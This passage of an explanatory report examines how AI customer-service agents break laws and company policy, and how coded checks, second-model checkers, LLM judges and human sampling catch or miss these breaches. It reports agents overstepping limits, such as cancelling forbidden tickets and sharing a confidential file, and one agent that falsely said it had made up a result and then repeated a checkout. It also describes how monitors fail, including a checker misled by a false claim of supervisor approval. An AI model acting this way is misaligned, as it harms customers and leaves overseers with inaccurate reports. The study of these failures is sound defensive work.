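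Sierra attributes part of the improvement to better searching. GPT-5.5 wrote more precise queries and ran about 9 searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2. The strongest agents also searched again when the conversation changed, such as when a customer mentioned a medical emergency that might call for a different procedure. Weaker agents searched once at the start and relied on those results.

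These scores don't mean that half of a bank's customers would get a false answer, because the tasks are deliberately hard and most real questions need far fewer than 18 documents. A failure can also be harmless, such as a request the agent leaves unfinished. But success in Sierra's *τ³-Bench* depends on changes to the database, so false statements to the customer can go uncounted, as with Thinkingbox.

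### When the answer itself breaks a rule

In the headphones example, a wrong answer becomes expensive only if the customer acts on it. Regulated firms have duties that apply to what they tell a customer, even if the customer doesn't act on it.

Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires their communications with the public to be fair and balanced and forbids false or misleading statements. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If a broker's AI agent invents a lower fee for a fund, the broker has a compliance problem even if the customer never buys the fund.

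The same rule also bars a firm from leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the message misleading. An agent can therefore quote a fund's past return correctly and still break the rule by not mentioning the risk. A check that compares each sentence with the source document will not catch this, because every sentence is true.

Firms in the UK must communicate in a way that is clear, fair and not misleading. Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to help them make informed decisions. Advice is restricted too, and a firm that is allowed to explain how pensions work often lacks permission to recommend a particular one. An agent can breach that limit with one friendly sentence, such as "in your position I'd move it", even if the recommendation is good.

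Declining to answer is a less reliable safeguard in regulated services than in a shop. Under US rules, a customer who tells the bank that a payment from their account was unauthorised starts a legal timetable for the bank's investigation, even without using any special words. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a 2023 report on chatbots that banks risk breaking the law if a chatbot fails to recognise that a customer is invoking their rights. Although "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a safe reply to a question about share prices, it is dangerous when a customer writes "I never made this payment". The agent has to recognise such a message and hand it off.

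Health regulators look mainly at the software's intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration and its British counterpart, the MHRA, treat software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. A pharmacy may intend its agent only to answer questions about opening hours and deliveries, but customers will still ask whether they can take two medicines together. Some rules deal with labelling. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label clinical messages written by generative AI and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. A message that meets these requirements complies with that law even if it gives the patient the wrong dose.

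A model's medical knowledge is also a poor guide to how well patients will do using it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported a trial in 2025 in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models, including GPT-4o, are now well out of date. But part of the gap arose because people left out details or didn't pick up on the model's suggestions, and a better model only partly solves that.

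People usually ask public services whether they qualify for something, and the person who asked can bear the whole loss from a wrong answer. Charles Richmond, a retired US Navy welder, asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an outdated rule, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that bad advice from an official could not entitle him to money that the statute denied him. Unlike a shop, which can choose to honour its agent's mistake, a benefits office often has no power to do so.

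### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners comply with city rules. On the same day, it published a plan for the responsible use of AI in city government. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI services and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses.

In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's MyCity chatbot was telling business owners to break the law. The chatbot said landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city forbids discrimination by source of income, with a narrow exception for some small buildings. It also told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and told shops and restaurants that they could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020.

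The chatbot had also given one journalist the right answer about vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff asked it the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A city official who asked once could have seen either answer. Ordinary testing should have caught an error this frequent, if anyone had thought to test that question.

Outsiders can't tell whether the voucher rule was missing from the business pages, the search missed it, or the model misread it. The chatbot's page warned that it might produce incorrect, harmful or biased content, which is an odd warning for an official website that people use to find out what the law requires.

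Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but left the chatbot online while the city worked on it, arguing that this is how new technology improves. The city strengthened the warning and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. Days after the first report, the Associated Press asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The chatbot answered yes, and recommended checking how much was damaged and telling customers.

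The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, looking for savings in the city's budget, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at about half a million dollars and said he would shut it down. By then it had been answering business owners' questions about the law for more than two years.

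## Breaches of company policy by agents that can act

New York City's chatbot could only answer questions, so its wrong answers caused harm mostly when business owners acted on them. An agent that can change customers' accounts can cause harm directly. For example, it can cancel a ticket that the airline's rules forbid it to cancel, then report the cancellation politely and accurately.

Breaches like this are easy to miss because the customer may be honest and every message from the agent may be true. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, describe the typical fault as a procedural one, such as paying a refund without first verifying the customer's identity or booking a flight without the customer's clear agreement. As with the retailer's day-34 refund, content filters and fact checks are unlikely to catch such faults.

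The company's software may not flag a breach either. Many tools carry out any correctly formatted request, so compliance with the policy depends on the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, as the support agent of a simulated airline. In 78% of the model's failures, the airline's database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

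### One cancellation, rule by rule

τ²-bench, the second version of Sierra's τ-bench, includes a simulated airline. In one task, a customer wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3, a basic economy ticket that is more than 24 hours old and has no travel insurance. The airline's policy forbids this. In a transcript from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), GPT-4o mini looked up the reservation, received all of these facts, cancelled the ticket anyway and promised the customer a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it refused to cancel the ticket.

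Kang and colleagues split the airline's policy into 43 separate rules. Five of them deal with cancellations, and a sixth applies to every change the agent makes:

| Rule | What a check of the rule needs |
|---|---|
| Get the customer's user ID | The conversation |
| If the customer doesn't know the reservation number, help find it | The conversation and the airline's records |
| Ask why the customer wants to cancel | The conversation |
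| If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, refuse and hand off | The records |
| Cancel only if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason | The records, plus the conversation for the reason |
| List the details and get an explicit "yes" first | The conversation |

To cancel a ticket, the agent sends a tool call that contains only the reservation number, so a program that reads only the call can't check any of the six rules. A program that can also read the airline's records can check the fourth rule and most of the fifth. Those checks would have been enough for reservation EHGLP3, because the customer's reason for cancelling doesn't matter without insurance.

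If the customer had bought insurance that covers illness but not a change of plans, the records alone would no longer show whether the tool call was right. It would be right if the customer had written "I'm in hospital" and wrong if they had written "I'd rather go in May".

Kang and colleagues found that a program can check 14 of the policy's 43 rules from the tool call alone. By their labels, another 10 need only a look at the records. The remaining 19, or 44%, depend at least partly on what the customer or the agent said.

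### How τ-bench and τ²-bench score a conversation

Sierra designed τ-bench to test whether agents follow rules like these. The airline part has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. Each task works as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer, following private instructions. One customer wants to change her flight to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles and, if that isn't possible, to cancel and rebook.
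2. The agent receives the airline's policy and a set of tools, some of which can change the database. In this case it must refuse the change, because the ticket is basic economy, but it may cancel, because the booking is less than 24 hours old.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer is finished.
4. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and checks that the agent's messages include any required facts, such as the amount of a refund.

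The task writers word each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is correct under the policy. τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, added a telecom company where the customer has to carry out some of the steps and the agent can only explain them. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the right response to each τ²-bench task is either to refuse a request that breaks the policy or to make the correct change.

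The score misses some breaches. Sierra acknowledges that an agent can process a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires and still pass, because the database ends up in the right state. Skipped steps seem to be common. Kang and colleagues found that, in airline tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 made 34% of its changes without a necessary look-up, such as reading the reservation before cancelling it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 15% of its changes this way.

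Refusal tasks have a different weakness. An agent passes them by changing nothing, so, as OpenRouter points out, an agent that refused to help any customer would pass them all.

The scoring can also be too strict. In one task the program searches the agent's messages for "23553", so an agent that gives the saving as "$23,552.50" fails.

Scores have risen a lot since Sierra's first tests in 2024, when GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks. OpenRouter, which routes companies' requests to models from many providers, listed 141 models in early December 2026. GPT-5.1 had the highest airline score, 80.0%, and another 83 models scored at least 70%. The top scores are too close for their order to mean much, but even the best models failed about one task in five.

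Faulty tasks explain only part of that. The best agent scored 83.1% on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the 26 airline tasks without known faults.

Other parts of the test are easier. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Sierra's results for the open-weight model Qwen3.5 as 82% for the airline, 84% for the shop and 98% for the telecom company.

Agents that talk to customers by phone do much worse. In Sierra's voice version of the test, from March 2026, three voice systems passed 26% to 38% of the tasks with realistic noise and interruptions, while text agents that reason before replying passed about 85%. The identity check was the most common obstacle, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or an email address can't find the account. *τ-Voice*, the accompanying paper, attributes 79% to 90% of the failures to the agents' behaviour. Many of these failures leave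 a customer without help but break no rule. Still, a company whose phone agent keeps turning away genuine customers may be tempted to loosen the identity check.

### A correct reply and a wrong account

Banerjee, Lan and Cao, of the business software company Salesforce, built a stricter test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which they updated in December 2026. It sets 555 tasks in nine areas of business, such as retail, travel and payments. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the actions the agent took, the details it entered, the order of the steps, what it told the customer, the final state of the records and what it must not do. The agent passes only if it meets every check.

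One run shows why a single kind of check isn't enough. A simulated customer made a $15.50 purchase through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed the payment, sent a receipt, added 155 loyalty points, logged the transaction and told the customer about the points. The customer then asked for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result, and a little later ran the whole checkout again.

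The agent's replies passed because they gave the right number of points for the purchase, 155. Its actions and their order also passed. But a second checkout had brought the customer's account to 310 points, and only the check on the final balance detected it.

Across all 16 systems tested, the agent's replies passed in 5,592 conversations, but the agent failed another check in 650 of these (12%). In most of the 650, it had left out a required step or done it too few times.

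Overall success rates ranged from 64.32% for both Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano to 83.60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. As usual, results were inconsistent when the tests were repeated. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds but passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three rounds.

Customer support was the hardest area. The systems averaged 56.35% there, about 21 points below travel, the next hardest. The highest score, 68%, came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranked twelfth overall. Part of the difficulty may come from the set-up. Before each reply, a classifier selects one specialised part of the agent to handle it, and customer support has 11 of these parts, more than any other area. If the classifier selects the wrong one, the model doesn't have the tools it needs.

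For 165 of the tasks, the list includes something the agent must not do, such as calling a certain tool, using another customer's details or changing a protected record. The systems stayed within those limits in 91.2% of their attempts but completed only 66.8% of the tasks correctly.

So the agent did something prohibited, or tried to, in about 1 attempt in 11. A forbidden tool call counts even if the tool rejects it. These tasks were designed to test the limits, so the rate should be lower in ordinary conversations.

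A company should also be careful about reading 91.2% as a measure of good judgement. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record of avoiding prohibited behaviour, at 95.2%, but ranked fourteenth of the 16 systems on overall success. It also made the fewest tool calls per task, which gave it fewer chances to break a rule.

### Facts the agent cannot see

Some breaches happen because the model never receives the information that would show an action is against policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The third file is a confidential headcount plan that HR had put there temporarily, but neither its name nor its location indicates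 this.

Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, built a test called PhantomPolicy from 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar cases in which the action was allowed. They ran five models that were current in early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. Each model carried out 54 to 59 of the 60 forbidden actions. The models also made mistakes in 2 to 8 of the 60 allowed cases.

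These high rates partly result from the test's design. Wu and Gong removed every label that could have warned the models, so a model could avoid a breach only by treating an ordinary request as suspicious. The test therefore doesn't measure how often breaches happen in a real company, but it shows that better reasoning won't prevent them when the model lacks the relevant fact.

A shop could run into the same problem. Suppose its fraud team freezes refunds on an account while it investigates, and records the freeze in a system the agent can't read. The agent finds a normal order from 12 days ago and pays the refund, which is the right decision given the information it has.

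The remedy is to give the missing facts to the agent or to whatever checks its actions. Wu and Gong built a checker called Sentinel that holds the organisation's records about people, documents and permissions. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a copy of those records and tests whether the result breaks any of seven rules. Its decisions were right 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at the content the agent was sending.

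That comparison favours Sentinel, because Wu and Gong wrote both the test cases and the records it used, and those records were complete. A real company's records are spread across many systems and are sometimes wrong.

### Rules about the conversation

A checker that has access only to the booking request can't determine whether the customer confirmed it, even with complete records. If the same request can follow either a clear confirmation or none, the checker has to treat the two cases alike and will be wrong about one of them.

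Kang and colleagues put a number on what this costs. Let $A$ be the action the agent proposes, $H$ the conversation and look-ups that came before it, and $p$ the probability, given both, that the action follows the policy. A checker that sees only $A$ has to estimate that probability without knowing $H$. Its average squared error can't be lower than

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)]$$

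The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when a checker has read everything. The second is the additional uncertainty when the checker has not read the conversation.

Suppose 80% of an agent's booking requests follow a clear yes and 20% don't, and nothing else matters. The first term is then zero, because anyone who reads the conversation knows the answer. The second is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The checker can either let every booking through and be wrong about 20% of them, or block every booking and be wrong about 80%. More computing power doesn't help, because the checker lacks the information to tell the two kinds of request apart.

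Kang and colleagues also tested this. They had a second copy of GPT 5.4 approve or block each change that the agent wanted to make, using the airline's full policy. When the checker could read the conversation between customer and agent, the agent succeeded in 26% of its attempts at tasks that required a change. When the checker could not read it, the agent succeeded in none of its 104 attempts. On tasks where the agent should refuse, it did slightly better when the checker could not read the conversation, succeeding in 99% of attempts compared with 96%. A company that tested only refusals would therefore have preferred the checker without the conversation, even though the agent completed no valid changes with it.

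### Correct approvals that mislead

An agent's own correct decisions can also lead it to breach policy. Suppose a customer is returning two expensive items, and each refund is large enough to need a manager's approval. A manager has approved the first, so the agent pays it. The agent then pays the second, although nobody has approved it.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this pattern in November 2026. An agent received ten requests in a row, such as to pay a refund or delete a file. The seventh was always forbidden. In half of the runs, the third request looked similar to the seventh but was allowed because someone had lifted the restriction. In the other half, the third request was ordinary, and everything else stayed the same.

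All 13 models broke the rule more often after the similar request, though for two of them the difference could be chance. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected, went from 84 violations in 1,536 runs (5%) to 813 (53%). Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. The increase was much smaller for some other models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 0 violations in 1,536 runs to 17.

The models seem to copy their earlier decision instead of checking the new item. When the researchers edited the history to show the agent skipping the third request, the agent became more likely to skip the seventh. When they asked models for a verdict before acting, most labeled the forbidden item "allowed".

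These were small open-weight models, and in most of the tests they guarded private data on a user's own device with their reasoning switched off. The prompts didn't state the rule, so the models had to infer it from the items. Larger models in customer service may well be less affected. However, the pattern also appeared in τ²-bench's telecom company, where Tian and colleagues explicitly told the models not to restore a suspended phone line after its contract had ended. Even with reasoning on, all four models they tried broke this rule more often after correctly restoring a similar line.

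This makes it harder for a company to investigate incidents by looking for the first wrong step, because every step before the breach was right. It also complicates testing, because an agent that refuses an unapproved refund when it is the only request in a test may still pay it when it follows another request.

Refused customers can also open a new chat and try again. If an agent wrongly grants a certain request 5% of the time, a customer who asks 14 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$).

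Writing each item's status next to it shrank the increase in violations by at least 87% in every model the researchers tested this way. A retailer could do something similar by having its order system return "manager approval: none" with each refund, which would also supply one of the facts that might otherwise stay hidden. Tian and colleagues found that retraining the models on paired examples worked even better, but a company that rents its model usually can't do that.

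### Rules in the prompt, in code and in a second model

A company can try to enforce its policy in three ways. It can put the rules in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them. It can have a program check each tool call before it runs. Or it can have a second language model read the conversation and approve or block each call.

Kang and colleagues compared all three on the 50 airline tasks. For the coded check, they used ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a written policy into Python code but can't read the conversation. Whenever the agent proposes to change a record, their own system, PolicyGuard, gives a second model the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for that type of change. The second model marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the change or blocks it with a note about what is missing. In these tests, the second model was another copy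 of the agent's model, and the agent kept the policy in its prompt throughout.

The percentages below are the shares of tasks that the agent passed in all four of its attempts.

| Agent | Enforcement | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks where it must refuse | 26 tasks where it must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Prompt only | 46% | 75% | 19% |
| GPT 5.4 | Prompt and code | 52% | 88% | 19% |
| GPT 5.4 | Prompt and second model | 58% | 100% | 19% |
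| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt only | 72% | 96% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt and code | 58% | 100% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt and second model | 78% | 100% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt only | 48% | 75% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt and code | 44% | 79% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt and second model | 60% | 100% | 23% |

ToolGuard's coded check made all three agents better at refusing, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse at serving customers. The code blocked valid changes, so the number of action tasks the agent passed every time fell from 13 to 5. ToolGuard also gave the agents a fixed error message, and they often retried with slightly different details. PolicyGuard's notes named the missing step, so the agent could usually go back and do it.

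The second model did best with every agent, and it made all of them refuse reliably. But the gains are less certain than they look, because they amount to only 6 tasks for GPT 5.4 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The improvement almost disappeared in the other two parts of τ²-bench. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, PolicyGuard raised the number of tasks passed every time from 68 to 69 of 114 for the shop, and from 22 to 23 of 114 for the telecom company. A company shouldn't expect a 12-point gain from adding a second model to its own agent.

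The second model is also a language model, so it can be wrong or misled. Even with PolicyGuard in place, the share of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 passed every time fell from 100% to 88% when the simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request.

The checklists can be wrong too, since a language model writes them. Kang and colleagues compared theirs with the airline's policy by hand and found that they captured 34 of the 43 rules exactly, 8 partly, and 1 not at all. They also listed three free bags for some passengers instead of four. PolicyGuard supplies the original policy alongside the checklists, which limits the damage from such errors but may not prevent it.

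A checker of this type can also be slow. The one that Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) rebuilt in *NOMOS* made the simulated conversations take 74% longer, while a coded check takes microseconds.

### Why some coded checks work better than others

Code can still help enforce policy, despite ToolGuard's poor result with Claude. Reddy and colleagues wrote only four checks by hand, each for one airline rule that a program can apply using the tool call and the records. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive.

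Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the check on whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time. All four were short rules written by the same people, yet their accuracy varied widely, so a company would have to measure each one to know whether it works. The checks added little in τ²-bench's shop, because the shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes.

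Writing rules by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had a language model extract them from the policy and then used ordinary software to check them for faults. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past that point. Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of the 53 for the shop survived the checks.

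The agent ran on Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model. With the surviving coded rules, the share of its changes to the airline's database that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure assumes a strict reading of the rule about confirmation, and a more lenient reading lowers it to 36.8%.

An agent can also commit fewer violations because it takes fewer actions of any kind. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, made 413 changes to the airline's database without the rules and 28 with them. Its score still went up, perhaps because nearly half of the airline tasks require a refusal.

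### What coded rules guarantee

Within its limits, a coded rule can guarantee compliance, which neither a prompt nor a second model can do. Like the line in the retailer's refund tool, a correct check on cancellations works the same way whichever model runs the agent, so it will block the cancellation of EHGLP3 every time.

Four conditions have to hold:

- A program can decide the rule from the tool call and the company's records.
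- Whoever wrote the code, whether a person or a model, translated the policy correctly.
- The records are accurate and up to date.
- The agent has no way to make the change without going through the check.

The last condition is easy to overlook. The checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote let a call through if they crash, so that a bug doesn't stop the agent from working. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an airline that wants a guarantee would have to block the call instead and accept that some customers will wait for a person.

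At most 24 of the airline's 43 rules meet the first condition, according to Kang and colleagues' labels. For a cancellation, those are the rule about flights already taken and the parts of the eligibility rule about the booking's age, the ticket class and whether the airline cancelled the flight. Code can't establish in the same way that the agent asked for the reason or that the customer agreed. Some systems search the customer's messages for set words, but Kang and colleagues note that this fails when people phrase things differently. For example, a search for "yes" would miss "go on then" and count "yes, but not the Tuesday one" as full agreement.

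A company can enforce more of its rules in code if it moves steps out of the conversation. If the customer logs in before the chat starts, picks the reason for cancelling from a menu and presses a button to confirm, the records will contain the customer's identity, reason and confirmation, and a program can check them. This makes the agent a little more like a web form, and it is harder to do over the phone.

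Even then, the guarantee is only that the change complies with the coded rules. An agent can still cancel the wrong one of a customer's two bookings if both qualify for cancellation. Neither ToolGuard nor PolicyGuard checks what the agent says when it isn't trying to change a record, so GPT-4o mini could still have promised the customer $208.

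## Monitoring, human review and handoff after release

A coded check can stop a forbidden refund before the agent pays it, but monitoring usually starts after the customer has read the reply. If the retailer's agent promises a full refund on day 34 and a reviewer reads the chat two days later, the customer already has the promise in writing. The retailer can still correct or honour the promise and stop the agent from repeating it, but more customers may receive the same promise the longer the fault goes unnoticed.

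### What a random sample finds

Suppose an agent handles a million chats a month, 100 of which contain a serious fault, and reviewers read a random 2% of all chats. Reading those 20,000 chats at two minutes each takes 667 hours, or roughly a month's work for four people. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, they will catch 2 of the 100 faults on average, and they have a 13% chance of catching none ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$).

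A sample like this gives only a rough idea of how often the agent fails. If the reviewers find two faults, the 95% confidence interval for the whole month's total is about 12 to 360. If the true number doubled to 200, the reviewers would still have a 24% chance of finding two or fewer, so the monthly report could show no change or an improvement.

Sampling is also slow to detect a new fault. If a document update makes the agent start quoting a wrong delivery fee, the first wrong quote to reach a reviewer will, on average, be the 50th. A fault that affects only ten customers has an 82% chance of never appearing in the sample.

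Reviewers find more faults if they choose which chats to read. Suppose half of the faults occur in 5% of the chats, such as those that mention a battery or end in a large refund. Reviewers who read 20,000 of those 50,000 chats would find about 20 faults, compared with 2 in a random sample of the same size. But they would need to know which chats are risky, and they would never see the other half of the faults. A company probably needs both kinds of sample, since it can estimate the overall rate only from the random one.

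### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every chat, which few companies could afford to pay people to do. The model, called an LLM judge, receives the conversation and the company's rules and flags replies that break the rules. Suppose it catches 90 of the 100 faults and wrongly flags 2% of the faultless chats. Employees would then have about 20,000 flagged chats to read, as many as in the random sample, but these chats would contain 90 faults instead of 2.

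Those rates are invented. To measure how well judges do, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, built 318 synthetic conversations between customers and agents: 85 for an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. They made them as follows:

1. They collected service guidelines from real companies and had a language model write more of the same kind.
2. A model rewrote some of the rules so that following the new version would break the original, for example by asking the customer for different information.
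3. An agent followed the altered rules while a simulated customer steered the conversation towards them.
4. Since the researchers knew which rules they had altered, they could label every violation without a person reading the conversation.

Each judge then received the original rules. For every turn, it had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns, 3.7 of which broke a rule.

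The table gives each judge's lowest and highest score across the three industries. A compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge also names the right rule.

| Judge | Violating turns flagged | Compliant turns labelled correctly | Conversations with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
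| Kimi-K2.5 | 87–93% | 73–79% | 18–26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The figures in the last column look alarming mostly because the conversations are long. A judge that gets 92% of turns right, with independent errors, would get every turn of a 16.6-turn conversation right only 25% of the time. Some errors would also do little damage in practice. In one insurance conversation, GPT-5 correctly found no violation in a polite goodbye but filed it under the rule about transfers to a human. Choosing the wrong rule accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns that Yang and colleagues reviewed by hand.

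Picking the wrong rule matters more when the agent has broken a rule, because its behaviour may be fine under the one the judge picked instead. This mistake explained 70% of the violations GPT-5 missed. In the airline conversations, GPT-5 also tended to accept behaviour that was only similar to what the rule required. For instance, it passed an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person.

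A small model trained on 1,400 examples from the airline did almost as well as the best large model. It also did well in healthcare and insurance, which were not in its training data. This is encouraging for companies that want a cheap judge, though the training and test examples came from the same process.

None of these rates carry over to ordinary traffic. Yang and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they kept an altered rule only if a judge model had missed the violation in a trial conversation. Everyday violations may be more obvious, but unlike those in the test, some may not be visible in the text. A judge that reads only the chat can't detect that a refund came 34 days after delivery if nobody mentioned the delivery date. Newer models have also replaced most of the judges in the table, so a company would have to test its own judge on its own conversations.

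### Summaries that change from run to run

Companies also learn about faults from customer complaints, and many now use a model to summarize the main themes. A manager who sees "wrong refund promises" in this week's summary but not in last week's may conclude that something has broken.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tested whether such summaries are stable enough for this. They gave eight models the same 100 records of customer feedback up to ten times and asked for the top reasons for feedback, the top pain points and the top feature requests. Software then matched the themes from each pair of runs by the meaning of their names. If two runs return $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, and $M$ of them match, the "theme churn" is

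$$1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

If each run lists five themes and they share two, the churn is 0.6. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average churn, 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest, 0.88. Even with the most stable model, more than half of the themes changed between runs on average, although the feedback was the same.

Some of that change is only in the wording. In a repeat with Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.55, but fell to 0.36 with a looser standard for matching names and rose to 0.81 with a stricter one. Even 0.36 would be high for a manager tracking changes from week to week.

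Sorting every record into fixed categories before asking the question reduced the churn from 0.77 to 0.10 with 1,000 records and Claude Opus 4.8. When a theme appeared in two runs, its count was also the same in both, whereas without the categories the counts differed by an average of 24%.

Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured stability, not accuracy, so a stable summary can be wrong every time. Fixed categories also seem likely to hide new problems. If the list has no entry for swollen batteries, the first reports may be filed under "damaged on arrival", which suggests the courier was at fault.

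### Two checks on the same reply

Most companies use several controls and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is faulty, and two checks, such as a filter and an LLM judge, read each reply before the customer does. Each check misses 20% of the faults. If their errors are independent, the share of replies that are faulty and get past both is

$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.0004$$

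or 4 in 10,000. If both checks miss exactly the same faults, the second one adds nothing, and 20 in 10,000 get through.

Real checks fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share $m$ of the faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m$ = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, 12% of the faults get through. That is 12 in 10,000 replies, three times as many as with independent errors.

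A company can measure how often two checks miss the same faults by running both on one set of known faults. Suppose the set has 200 faults and each check misses 40. If the checks were independent, about 8 faults would get past both. If 24 do, the second check misses 60% of the faults the first one let through, which the company would not learn from testing the checks separately and finding a 20% miss rate for each.

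Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same faults. If 100 in every 10,000 replies are faulty and every check misses the same 2% of them, at least 2 faulty replies will get through no matter how many such checks the company adds.

A check can miss an agent's error when both rely on the same information. If last year's returns policy is still in the document store, the agent quotes it, and a judge that compares the reply with the same document approves it. A human reviewer who looks up the same page may approve it too. If the fraud team records a freeze in a system that neither the agent nor the judge can read, both will treat the refund as valid.

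An agent and its checker can also make the same errors if they use the same model, though the overlap may be smaller than expected. In the published tests of PolicyGuard, both used the same model, and the checker still stopped many of the agent's breaches, perhaps because it had a checklist and a narrower task.

CompliBench offers some indirect evidence that a good enough model can catch much of what another misses. Each altered rule had already led one judge to miss a violation, yet Gemini 3 Pro flagged more than 90% of the resulting violations, while the older GPT-4o flagged only 51% to 57%. But the first judge might also have caught some of them on a second try. The mental health chatbot Ash is a more direct example, since it nearly always gave users crisis resources when its safety classifier had missed the risk.

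It therefore seems better to combine checks that work in different ways, such as a coded check that compares the refund with the delivery date and a judge that reads the conversation. Two judges that read the same text and documents have a lot in common, even if they come from different providers.

### Who Gives A Crap's price rise

In July 2026 an AI agent at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, confirmed an incorrect price. The company had emailed its subscribers about an increase of a few dollars. One customer's email said the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, which more than doubles the price per roll. The 24 was a typo, and the new price was $69.50 for the same 48 rolls.

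The customer wrote back to question the increase. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" and repeated the wrong figures. It also apologised for the "unclear messaging".

The customer was the first to doubt the price. The published accounts don't identify who then told the company that its agent had confirmed the price. The news site SmartCompany first reported the story, with images of both emails, so it seems more likely that the customer or a journalist told the company than that one of its own reviewers did.

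Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that, after one wrong email to a customer, the company shut the agent down, sent a correction, and found and fixed the cause. The company was still considering what part AI should play in its customer support. Its response was quick and fairly complete, which suggests that it had a working way to switch the agent off.

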